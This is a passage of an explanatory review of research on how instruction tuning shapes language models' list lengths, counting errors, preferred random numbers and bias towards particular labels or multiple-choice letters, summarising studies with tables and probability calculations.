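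A model that lists more items tends to miss fewer. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with an older system built on BERT, a smaller language model. Llama missed far fewer entities but more often marked text that was not an entity. The paper's explanations don't involve instruction tuning. It attributes the difference to Llama's broader knowledge from its original training, and adds that the vague "miscellaneous" category led the model to mark too much.

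Tuned models also list too many keyphrases, the short phrases that sum up a document's topics. In *Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation*, Mohan, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Mini and GPT-4o on five datasets. The models produced about ten phrases per document, more than smaller models trained specifically for the task did.

Mohan and colleagues then told the models to give only the most relevant phrases. For phrases that appear word for word in the document, Llama's F1 rose on three datasets, in one case from 35.5 to 39.0, which suggests its lists had been too long for those datasets. F1 fell from 48.3 to 45.1 on a fourth dataset, probably because the shorter lists left out correct phrases, and barely changed on the fifth. The same model can therefore list too many phrases for one dataset and about the right number for another.

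Older keyphrase systems mostly had the opposite problem of listing too few phrases. *Exclusive Hierarchical Decoding for Deep Keyphrase Generation* (2020) found that models trained for the task did this on most datasets, especially with phrases that did not appear in the document. The change may not be due to instruction tuning alone, because the newer models are also much larger and learned from far more text. Testing the base version of Llama 3 8B on the same documents would help to separate these causes.

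### When the request states the number

Some requests specify how many items to list, and others leave the number open. In *How Many Answers Should I Give?*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted 6,857 reading questions this way. A question about the two official languages of Puerto Rico calls for two answers, while a question about which countries the Danube flows through gives no number, so the reader has to find all ten in the passage. Among questions taken from real Google searches, 75.9% gave no indication of the number, compared with 26.4% and 29.4% in two datasets whose questions were written by paid workers.

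Zhang and colleagues also showed that language models listed too many or too few answers even before chatbots. They trained small models to answer such questions in different ways. On the questions from Google searches, a model that marked every word belonging to an answer had a precision of 61.3% and a recall of 68.8%, which suggests that it listed too many answers. A model that first predicted the number of answers and then chose that many had a precision of 55.0% and a recall of 46.1%, which suggests that it listed too few. Both were built on RoBERTa and neither had learned to follow general instructions, so the training method alone was enough to change the direction of the error.

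Stating the number does not guarantee that a model will produce it. Psychologists test whether young children understand counting with "give-N" tasks, in which the child has to hand over a certain number of objects. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, adapted this test by asking tuned models to write a letter or word a set number of times, from 10 to 100 in steps of ten. They used four kinds of prompt:

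- **Explicit counting** told the model to count, using numbers or other markers.
- **Spontaneous counting** said nothing about how to count.
- **Mental counting** let the model count, but not in writing.
- **Forbidden counting** told it not to count at all.

When told to count explicitly, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors in valid trials. Llama 3.3 70B made one and GPT-4.1 made three. The reasoning model QwQ-32B made 57, mainly because it counted correctly in its reasoning and then lost count when copying the items into its answer. Numbering the items makes stopping at the right point much easier, because the model only has to compare the last number it wrote with the number requested.

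With no instruction about counting, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted systematically in only one trial, and the other models never did. Accuracy fell, and errors grew as the requested number rose. Llama 3.3 70B tended to write too many items. When counting was forbidden, Gemini tended to write too many letters and GPT-4.1 too few.

When Hou and colleagues gave Llama a sequence and asked how many items it contained, it made the opposite error and gave answers that were too low. Both errors could occur because the model's internal tally is lower than the true number, which would make it report too few items in a sequence it reads and write too many before it stops. Hou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

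Repeating one word 70 times is also an unusual task. A model may end an ordinary list because it has run out of suitable items, but a repeated word provides no such signal. Hou and colleagues found broadly similar results when they asked for varied letters instead, although randomly chosen letters don't indicate when to stop either.

Models can return the wrong number of items even when asked for a small, exact number, if the request has other demands. Eicher and Irgolič (2024), in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant 1.2 to pick exactly three items from lists of 5 to 26 letters or numbers. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned the right number much more often when it chose the items first and put them into a machine-readable format in a separate step. The change affected Claude Instant less. Eicher and Irgolič also counted badly formatted answers as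 failures, and did not report whether the wrong answers had too many or too few items.

### When lists run short and when they run long

Models most clearly list too many items when a text offers many candidates and the rule for including them is loose, as with keyphrases, biomedical concepts and entities in English. They list too few when they have trouble finding candidates, as with obscure facts and perhaps with entities in Hebrew and Korean. A model may list every candidate that seems plausible enough, in which case the length of its list would depend on how many it found, and that can be more or fewer than the number of correct ones.

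This explanation does not cover the multiple-choice tests by Xu and colleagues, where Llama 3.1 70B selected too few candidates even though all of them were in the prompt. It also does not apply to the give-N tests, where finding candidates is not the difficulty.

The studies of entities, biomedical concepts, keyphrases and give-N tasks show that tuned models can list too many items, but not that tuning is the reason, because none compared a tuned model with its own base version. A comparison of matched models supports only a limited conclusion about short lists: three tuned models given no examples produced lists of one or two items more often than their base versions did with five examples.

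## Does instruction tuning distort counting and number choice?

When researchers compared models before and after instruction tuning, the tuned models often had a stronger preference for certain numbers, both in counting and in picking a number at random. There is little evidence that tuning makes models worse at counting. Base models miscount too, and several studies trace counting errors to limits that exist without tuning.

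### Why a preferred number is not an inability to count

If a model is given a list of 11 items and answers "12", it may have lost count, or it may have counted fairly well but have a bias towards answering "12". If it loses count, its accuracy should fall steadily as lists get longer, whereas a bias towards "12" should produce that answer for lists of both 11 and 13 items and make the model accurate on lists of 12.

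Both can happen at once. A simple way to picture this is to give each possible answer k a score:

score(k) = how strongly the list supports k × how readily the model writes k

Suppose a list has 11 items, and a model's reading of it gives 11 a score of 0.40, 12 a score of 0.35 and 13 a score of 0.25. If the model also has a preference for 12 that doubles its score, 12 rises to 0.70 and the model gives the wrong answer. If the scores had been 0.90 for 11 and 0.10 for 12, the same preference would have left 11 ahead. A preferred number therefore matters most when the model is unsure of the count. The preference is easier to measure when a user asks for a random number, because there is no correct count.

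### How seven models miscounted the same lists

Ait Hou and colleagues tested list counting by giving all seven tuned models the same 1,300 prompts, which asked for only an integer in reply. For each list length from 3 to 15, they used 20 lists of each of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings. All the models used greedy decoding.

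To detect a bias towards even answers, the researchers subtracted accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items from accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14. In the table, this even-odd gap covers all five kinds of list, but the other columns cover common words only.

| Model | Even-odd gap | Accuracy | Wrong answers that were too low | Most frequent wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.40 | 70% | 46% | 12, 14, 8 |
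| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 0.39 | 45% | 92% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.36 | 58% | 75% | 12, 13, 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.24 | 38% | 94% | 10, 11, 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.10 | 86% | 11% | 13, 14, 15 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05 | 30% | 95% | 11, 8, 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.24 | 43% | 99% | 11, 10, 12 |

Qwen 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of 11, for which it usually answered 12. It correctly counted 75% of the lists of 12 but none of the lists of 15, for which it mostly answered 14. If it were simply losing track, its accuracy would not have recovered between 11 and 12 words.

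OLMo favoured a few mid-sized numbers. On lists that mixed several languages, it was right 65% of the time when the answer was 11 and 80% when it was 14, but only 10% when it was 12 and never when it was 13. Across all the prompts, 11 and 14 were also its most common wrong answers, so luck probably explains much of its success with them. Llama mostly under-counted. On common-word lists, it was right at least 75% of the time for up to eight items, but at most 15% of the time for longer lists.

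These patterns overlap, since nearly all of OLMo's wrong answers on common words were also too low. They also don't hold for every model in a family. The smaller Gemma 2 9B did worse on even-length lists than on odd-length ones because it gave the same mid-sized number for many of the longer lists.

Ait Hou and colleagues also tested the common explanation that models miscount because tokenisation breaks items into confusing pieces. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the result does not rule out every effect of tokenisation.

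The leaning towards even numbers persisted across three paraphrases in Gemma 27B and the two smaller Qwen models. It also persisted in Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B when the model had to state how many arguments it would pass to a software tool. When the items appeared in a paragraph about warehouse stock, Gemma kept its gap between even and odd lengths, but Qwen 32B failed on most lengths of both kinds.

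### The correct count inside the model

Even when these models answered wrongly, their activations usually contained the right count. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. Ait Hou and colleagues found the count in them with a linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations:

predicted count = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the activations at the position where the model is about to answer. The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b to make the prediction close to the true count on four fifths of 520 common-word lists. They then rounded the predictions for the remaining fifth to the nearest integer to test them, and repeated this until they had tested every list.

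When the model answered wrongly, the probe recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled counts was right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common true count would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the number the model wrote. On wrong answers, it was right only 40% to 76% of the time, so the true count was easier to recover from the activations than the model's wrong answer.

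When the researchers trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, it predicted about 10 for every longer list and was never right, so it had not found a general counter inside the model. Even a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

Something late in the network often seems to override the count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes this in small tuned models that counted lists of ten words. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for it by altering the output of one late component, an MLP. Reversing and halving that output corrected 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. Models that make the same mistake may therefore make it for different reasons. Even in Qwen 32B, the change broke 182 answers and fixed only 84.

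Making the models enumerate the items before giving a total worked much better. Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B were then right on 98% to 100% of 120 lists, and OLMo was right on all the even lengths and 97% of the odd ones. The three models could therefore count at these lengths, and their errors came from having to answer at once. R1-Distill writes out its reasoning before it answers, yet its gap was almost as large as Qwen 32B's, so reasoning alone was not enough. Ait Hou and colleagues did not test whether enumerating would help R1-Distill.

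### What tuning changed in counting

For two Qwen models, Ait Hou and colleagues compared the tuned version with its base model on common-word lists.

| Model | Gap, base | Gap, tuned | Wrong answers that were 8, 12 or 14, base | Wrong answers that were 8, 12 or 14, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.47 | 0.77 | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.22 | 0.53 | 45% | 65% |

Both base models already had a gap in accuracy between even and odd lengths, so tuning did not create the preference, but it seems to have strengthened it. The wider gap alone is weak evidence of this, because it would also appear if tuning improved counting only on even lengths. The rise in the share of wrong answers that were 8, 12 or 14 is stronger evidence.

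Greedy decoding may exaggerate the change, because when two answers are almost tied, a small shift in probability can reverse the greedy answer. However, tuned Qwen 32B had a strong preference when asked about one set of 11 items, giving "2" a probability of 88.5% as the second digit and "1" a probability of 11.1%. Comparing the base and tuned models' probabilities would show how much tuning changed them.

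In OLMo 2 32B, the preference appeared later. The base model's wrong answers tended to be 4, 5 or 6, and only 7% were the mid-sized number that the final model favoured. That share rose to 17% after DPO and 28% in the final model. The supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, which came between the base model and DPO, couldn't be used in this comparison because it nearly always offered to write a Python program instead of giving a number. The rise therefore can't be assigned to a single stage.

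OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Ait Hou and colleagues could look for a cause. They counted how often each integer appeared in 50,000 documents from the original training data. Overall, the model was more accurate on frequent integers, with a correlation of 0.66. But among lists of eight or more items, where most of the errors occurred, the correlation was −0.12. They also checked the preference data and found that the preferred answers did not contain OLMo's favourite number more often than the rejected ones did. The cause could be some other feature of the data, or how the model generalised from it.

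Tuning also changed which answers models preferred in a letter-counting test. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how many times a letter occurred in a word, using 10,000 examples in which the answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while the base Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. After tuning, most models alternated between "1" and "2". Accuracy was still only about 40%, compared with 33% for guessing.

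Most of these models switched from one poor strategy to another, without learning to count letters or losing an ability they had before. Part of the switch could be due to the prompts, since Datta and colleagues worded them differently for base and tuned models. In both base and tuned models, late layers reduced the probability of the correct answer, even though probes could usually find it earlier in the network.

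### How to compute a model's random choices exactly

Most researchers study models' random choices by asking for a number many times and counting the answers. With a hundred possible answers, a hundred requests give only a rough estimate of their probabilities. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Samar Ansari instead computed the probability of every answer directly. Ansari asked the model for a random integer between 1 and N, where N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100, and told it to reply with only the number.

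The method works as follows:

1. Append a candidate answer, such as "17", to the prompt.
2. Read off the model's probability for each token of the answer, given everything before it, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Multiply the result by the stop factor, which is the probability that the model stops immediately after the answer.
4. Do the same for the answer with a space in front, which most models store as a different token, and add the two results.
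5. Repeat this for every number from 1 to N, then divide each result by their total so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Before the division in the last step, the formula is

P(n) = Σᵥ [ Πᵢ P(vᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of v) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

where v stands for each spelling of the number n, and vᵢ for its tokens.

The stop factor distinguishes an answer from longer answers that start with the same digits. Suppose a model starts its answer with "1" 40% of the time, follows that with "7" half the time, and then stops 90% of the time. The probability of 17 is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.18. If the model stops after "1" only 2% of the time, the probability of the answer 1 is 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008. Without the stop factor, the estimate for 1 would be 0.40, which also includes the answers 10 to 19.

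The total in the last step is how often the model gives a valid number and nothing else. Ansari left out models whose total was below 10%, because the remaining probabilities would describe only a small part of their behaviour. This removed two of the 17 pairs of base and tuned models.

To check the computed figures, Ansari sampled 5,000 answers from one small model. Only 14.4% were a valid number and nothing else, compared with a computed 15.0%, and the most common number made up 58.7% of those valid answers, compared with a computed 57.9%. The computation omits unusual spellings, such as "1" and "7" as separate tokens in a model that has a single token for "17", so it is exact only for the spellings it covers.

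### What tuning did to random choices

In all 15 remaining pairs, the tuned model's choices were further from uniform than the base model's. The table gives results for five of these pairs on numbers from 1 to 30. TVD is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely, and its highest possible value here is 0.967.

| Model | TVD, base | TVD, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
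|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |

Of the 15 models, instruction tuning changed SmolLM2 the least and Gemma 3 4B the most. Tuned Gemma gave 17 a probability of 99.96%, so it would pick 17 almost every time it was asked for a random number. Decoder settings would not explain this, since Ansari found that a common setting that discards unlikely tokens moved the distributions by only 0.035 at the median.

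Tuning also changed which kinds of number the models avoided. With numbers up to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 (excluding 100) 92% of the probability they would have under a uniform choice, while the typical tuned model gave them almost none. For other multiples of 5, the figure fell from 110% to 16%. Base models did not avoid round numbers at any range.

By contrast, base models already avoided the ends of the range. They chose the endpoints, 1 and N, 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number between them. Tuned models almost never chose them. A preference for odd numbers was less consistent. When the range went up to 100, tuned models showed this preference in 27 of 33 tests after Ansari excluded the favourite number, the multiples of 5 and the endpoints. When the range went up to 20 or 30, a third of the tests showed a preference for even numbers instead.

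Tuning did not give the models a common favourite number. In the range up to 30, the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. Base Qwen3 1.7B chose 17 more than any other number, but its tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99.3% and almost never chose 17. The most common favourite in the range up to 100 was 42, but it was the favourite in only 13 of 33 tests. Models agreed more on small ranges, and 7 was the favourite between 1 and 10 in 28 of the 33 tests. But 7 was also the favourite of 11 of the 16 base models, so a lot of that agreement existed before tuning.

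The comparison is limited because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and Ansari mainly used one wording. The base models also saw two solved examples, while the tuned models saw none. The example answers were 4 for the range 1 to 7 and 9 for 1 to 12. Neither is an endpoint, so the examples may be partly why the base models avoided endpoints. They are unlikely to explain why the base models chose round numbers freely, since neither answer was round.

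An earlier study, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), avoided that problem by giving no examples to either kind of model. West and Potts collected 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10 from each of several versions of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform. 7 was the most common answer from both kinds of model, but the tuned versions chose it far more often. Among the tuned versions, the one with only supervised fine-tuning was closest to uniform, and Meta's own was furthest from it.

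The effect was different when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned versions spread their choices more evenly over the eleven numbers than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Truly random sequences of ten would most often contain three repeats, as the base models' sequences did, but the tuned models' sequences most often contained none. A bias in a single choice therefore does not necessarily carry over to a list.

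The preference can also move to another number when a prompt rules out the favourite. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one tuned model chose 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a number between 1 and 100. When the request ruled out 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of cases. It also chose heads in 85% of imaginary coin flips, so such preferences are not limited to numbers. Five other tuned model families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1, so not all tuned models avoid endpoints. The test included no base models, so it cannot show how much of the preference came from tuning.

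### Limits on counting that do not come from tuning

Models can count accurately only up to a limit, even when they have no preferred number. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas, and asked for the number of items. They tested one length after another and recorded whether each answer was exactly right. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it usually gives the exact count. They estimated it as the cut-off that best separated shorter lengths, where more than half the answers were right, from longer ones, where fewer than half were.

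The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically stayed high, then fell sharply from above 80% to below 20% over a range only a tenth as long as the capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, counted almost perfectly up to 317 items before it failed. Capacity also depended on the format. One leading model reached 89 items with commas between them but only 19 with section signs (§).

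Past this limit, wrong answers tended to be round numbers or to be off by a round amount. In 32 of 47 errors, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low. It often made the same error when it had to answer in words, so it was not just dropping a digit as it wrote the number.

Among 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on produced a median change in capacity of zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that identical items give a model no way to match a running count to its position in the list. A model that writes "37" partway through a string of identical letters cannot tell which letter it had reached. Different words do let a model keep its place, which is probably why enumeration worked so well for Ait Hou and colleagues.

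Dai and Fan did not compare base models with tuned ones, but other work shows that counting can fail without tuning. The models tested in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) included the base models Pythia 410M and Mistral 7B v0.1. Probes recovered the correct count almost perfectly, but the direction that encoded it was nearly at right angles to the output layer's directions for digits, so changing the internal count hardly changed which digit the model wrote. On one test of Qwen3 8B, a probe was right 98.7% of the time, while the model picked the right digit only 13.7% of the time. Garcia argues that ordinary training rarely corrects this because so few of the digits in text come from counting.

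The size of a model's network can also limit how accurately it counts, and instruction tuning does not change that size. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) shows mathematically that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can count different tokens perfectly when its internal vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. With a larger vocabulary, the vectors for different tokens interfere with one another, and exact counting becomes numerically unstable. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch showed the predicted drop in accuracy.

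### Accuracy depends on what the items mean

A reliable counting procedure should work equally well on cities and chemicals. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, tested this by having models count lists of addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers and symbols. The lists ranged from fewer than 20 items to more than 500, with vertical bars between items and no duplicates. For each model, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the kinds of item it counted best and worst.

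The gap was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. With 80 lists of each kind, chance could plausibly explain Kimi's gap but not o3's. Differences in token counts did not explain the result, since every model still had a gap of more than 25 points when Ríos-García and colleagues matched the lists by tokens instead of items. Putting tags around each item left o3's gap unchanged but almost eliminated DeepSeek's.

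Further tuning changed how accurately a model counted some kinds of item. Ríos-García and colleagues tested six versions of Tulu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned model. Other researchers had trained these versions further on three sets of preference data unrelated to counting. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 22% to 20% or 21%. But accuracy on addresses fell from 16% to between 9% and 12% in all six versions, while accuracy on phone numbers rose from 20% to as much as 30% in some. These figures come from small numbers of lists, so chance may explain some of the individual changes. Tuning can therefore affect counting errors without giving a model a preferred number.

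In early trials with long lists, more than half of each model's wrong counts were multiples of 10. The tuned models in Ansari's test almost never chose multiples of 10 as random numbers. The two studies used different models, but their results differ so much that tuning probably doesn't just make some numbers more likely in every task. A model may give a round estimate when it is uncertain of a long count but avoid round numbers as poor answers to a request for a random one.

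## Do tuned models favour frequent labels?

In most comparisons of matched models, the tuned version spread its answers across the labels more fairly than its base version. The main exceptions are older models answering exam questions, where the label chosen more often after tuning was not obviously a frequent one. Whether tuned models favour frequent labels also depends on what "frequent" means.

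### Three meanings of "frequent"

Suppose a model sorts news stories into "sport", "business" and "obituary", and chooses "business" too often. That label could be frequent in three ways:

- **In the prompt's examples.** The prompt contains eight solved examples, and six of them have the label "business".
- **In the tuning data.** The developers' example answers used "business" as a label more often than "obituary".
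- **In ordinary text.** "Business" is a commoner word than "obituary", so a model that has learned to predict text may give it a higher probability before reading the story.

Only tuning can create a preference for labels that are common in the tuning data. The other two preferences can exist in a base model, and tuning could strengthen or weaken them.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) reported in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3, a base model, favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt's examples and labels whose names were common in its original training text. Their paper prompted much of the later work on correcting label bias, but it did not compare models before and after tuning.

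A related hypothesis is that a model might lean towards "A" in multiple-choice questions, whatever the first option contains. "A" is also an English word that often begins sentences, while "B", "C" and "D" rarely stand alone.

### Labels that are common in the prompt

Reif and Schwartz found that uneven examples in a prompt notably raised bias only when one label appeared once or not at all. They tested 197 two-label tasks, making each label the more common one in turn.

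The tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B were less affected by an uneven mix of labels in the examples than the base versions were. Tuning therefore weakened the preference for labels that are common in the prompt, the opposite of the claimed effect.

Examples can still change which label a model favours. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-30B, a base model, avoided option C when given no examples but favoured it when given five. They found no regular pattern in such changes, even among models of the same family.

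### Bias across 279 classification tasks

Reif and Schwartz also made the broadest comparison of base and tuned models. It covers five pairs of models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families and 279 English tasks, each with a fixed set of labels. The prompts contained up to 16 examples.

With two examples or none, the relative standard deviation of accuracy across labels (RSD) was around 0.9 for base models and 0.6 or more for tuned ones. In a balanced task with two labels, a model would have an RSD of 0.9 if it were right on 95% of the inputs with one label and 5% of those with the other. Accuracies of 80% and 20% would give an RSD of 0.6. Tuning therefore reduced the bias, but tuned models still did far better on some labels than on others.

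Eight examples brought RSD down to about 0.4, which corresponds to 70% and 30%. Further examples helped little or not at all.

Part of this improvement may come from higher accuracy, because RSD divides the spread by overall accuracy. If a model's accuracy on two equally common labels rose from 60% and 20% to 80% and 40%, its RSD would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, although the gap between the labels would still be 40 points. Llama 2's tuned versions also had an advantage. About a fifth of the examples in one collection they were tuned on came from the same source as the test, so they may have seen some of the test questions.

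BiasScore, which uses the models' average probabilities, often rose after tuning. Reif and Schwartz infer that tuned models became more confident on some labels but not on others. A tuned model could give more balanced answers even as its probabilities became less balanced. Its remaining preference for certain labels might then show up on harder inputs.

Neither measure identifies which label a model prefers. A model that always chose the rarest word on the list would have the same RSD as one that always chose the most common word. These results show that tuning reduced one form of label bias in models from 2023, but they don't show whether the bias ever favoured frequent labels.

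In 18 of the study's tasks, the labels had no meaning of their own, such as "A" and "B" or "1" and "2". The models were usually less biased on these tasks than on the full set, especially with few examples, but tuned models that saw eight or more examples were often more biased on them. The lower bias may be because words such as "positive" carry associations from ordinary text that letters lack, but the 18 tasks also differed from the others in content.

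### News topics before and after tuning

A more recent comparison, Kumar's *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), does identify the labels. It tested the base and tuned versions of LLaDA 8B on 1,000 Reuters news articles from 1987. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one, so its results may not carry over to the models behind most chatbots.

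Kumar asked the base and tuned versions of a model whether each article expressed each of 20 topics, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The difference between how often the model assigned a topic and how often the topic was correct averaged 10.45 percentage points for the base version and 5.54 for the tuned one.

Both gaps are large. The articles had 1.2 topics on average, so the average topic applied to only about 6% of them. Even after tuning, the average error was almost as large as that rate.

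The base version assigned the most common topic, "earn" (company earnings), too often and most of the rare topics too seldom. It also overused some less common topics, including livestock. The tuned version was closer to the true rates on most topics, but it assigned "trade" much too often.

F1 scores for individual topics support this. Their average, which counts rare and common topics equally, rose from 38.2 to 67.2 after tuning. The score for "earn" stayed at 84, while the one for soybeans rose from 8 to 74. Tuning therefore helped mainly with topics on which the base version had scored poorly.

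Kumar also tested Dream 7B, another diffusion model. Its average F1 across topics rose from 58.1 to 64.8, but its F1 over all decisions pooled together fell slightly, from 63.7 to 62.5. The pooled score depends mostly on common topics, so the model may have improved on rare topics and become slightly worse on common ones.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show:

- Kumar used 200 labelled articles to choose how high the "yes" score had to be before a topic counted as assigned. The reported rates therefore describe the models after a correction.
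- The choice of cutoff aimed for the best pooled F1, which may itself have favoured common topics.
- Asking whether a topic was the article's main one raised the tuned version's pooled F1 from 60.6 to 80.5. That is as large as the gain from tuning, which was from 40.6 to 60.6.
- The paper's description of the dataset lists different topics from those in its results, so the figures for single topics deserve less trust than the overall change.

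The study also shows that a preference for the first label in a prompt can be mistaken for a preference for frequent labels. In another version of the test, Kumar listed all the topics in one prompt, with a blank to fill in for each. Base LLaDA answered "yes" in the first blank for every article. That blank was for "earn", so the model seemed to have an extreme preference for the most frequent topic. But when Kumar reordered the topics, the preference moved to whichever came first. In a test on emotions, where "admiration" came first, the model answered "yes" to it for 99.4% of the comments, although only about 5% expressed admiration.

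### Option letters in multiple-choice questions

Tuning has sometimes increased selection bias, the preference for an option's letter or position. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, the ARC school science questions and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the correct letters, in percentage points, for prompts without examples.

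| Model | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned | ARC, base | ARC, tuned | CommonsenseQA, base | CommonsenseQA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 | 14.3 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 | 12.8 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 24.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 25.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 6.7 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 15.9 | 6.5 |

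After tuning, the bias rose in four of the five pairs on MMLU and in three on ARC, but fell in all five on CommonsenseQA. Falcon 7B's results are much weaker evidence than the others because both versions scored close to chance. Llama 2 70B's bias on MMLU tripled, and it still rose from 1.9 to 7.7 points when the prompts contained five examples.

The prompt format may explain some of the increase. Zheng and colleagues gave the tuned models plain text without the chat template those models had learned to answer. The format cannot explain all of the increase, though, because it produced less bias on CommonsenseQA.

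Almeida Carneiro and colleagues did use chat templates in *CARTE*, the benchmark about French regions, and the tuned versions were less biased. With no examples in the prompt, tuning reduced the total variation distance (TVD) between chosen and correct letters from 17.3 to 9.1 points in Gaperon 8B. The drop was much larger in Gemma-4-E2B, but most of the difference between its two versions disappeared when both were given an example, so the smaller change in Gaperon is probably a better guide to the effect of tuning.

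The comparison for Mistral 7B is rougher because its tuned versions came from later base models than the one tested. The base model's TVD was 6.4 points, compared with 2.7 and 4.4 for the two tuned versions. One tuned version had the same accuracy as the base model, 59.7%, so higher accuracy does not explain its lower bias.

Newer models still show selection bias. Ten of the 32 open-weight models in *CARTE* answered more than 65% of the questions correctly without examples. All ten were tuned, and their TVD ranged from 2.7 points for Luciole 23B to 10.7 for Qwen3.5 9B. Smaller or weaker tuned models were much more biased. Luciole 1B chose B on 55% of questions, and Vigogne 7B chose D or E on 87%.

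High accuracy limits how much the strongest models can favour particular labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 95% of the *CARTE* questions correctly, so its TVD on them could not have been above about 5 points. It could be larger on harder questions. When Zheng and colleagues corrected for selection bias, the answers that changed were usually low-confidence ones.

### Do models choose "A" because it is a common word?

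Survey questions are a good test of letter preferences because they have no correct answer to influence the model's choice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. They rearranged the answers into many orders and averaged the probability of "A". Each answer appears under "A" equally often, so a model with no letter preference would give "A" an average probability of 50% on questions with two options. If a model gives it 80%, its "A" bias is 30 percentage points.

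All the models were substantially biased towards the letter "A", especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias remained when the researchers moved "A" to other positions, so it was not only a preference for the first option. Tuned and base models were about equally biased.

These results fit the idea that models choose "A" more often because it is a common word, but they don't establish it. "A" may also be a common answer in the quizzes and exams in the models' original training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. Tuning made little difference to the bias, so neither explanation would support the claim that tuning causes it.

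Tests whose questions have correct answers support the hypothesis less. In *CARTE*, base Gaperon chose A on 32% of questions and E on 6%, although each was correct about a fifth of the time. Its tuned version chose A on 21%, about as often as A was correct, and mildly preferred C. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured C, choosing it on 32.3% of the balanced MMLU questions that Zheng and colleagues used, compared with 22.5% for A.

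Tuning moved Falcon 40B further from "A". When every correct answer was at A, its accuracy fell from 46.3% to 38.3% after tuning, while its accuracy with every correct answer at D rose by 21 points. "D" is not a common word, so word frequency would not predict the letter preference that tuning strengthened here.

Zheng and colleagues also considered whether models prefer the letters that are most common in their training data. If so, models trained on the same data should prefer the same letters, but the preferred letters differed between sizes of Llama and between sizes of Llama 2. The researchers suggest that the preference depends on several things, including the order of the training data and the size of the model.

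Some models answer more accurately with one kind of label than with another. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, asked 20 tuned models the same MMLU questions with different option labels. Average accuracy was 63.1% with the numbers 1 to 4, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

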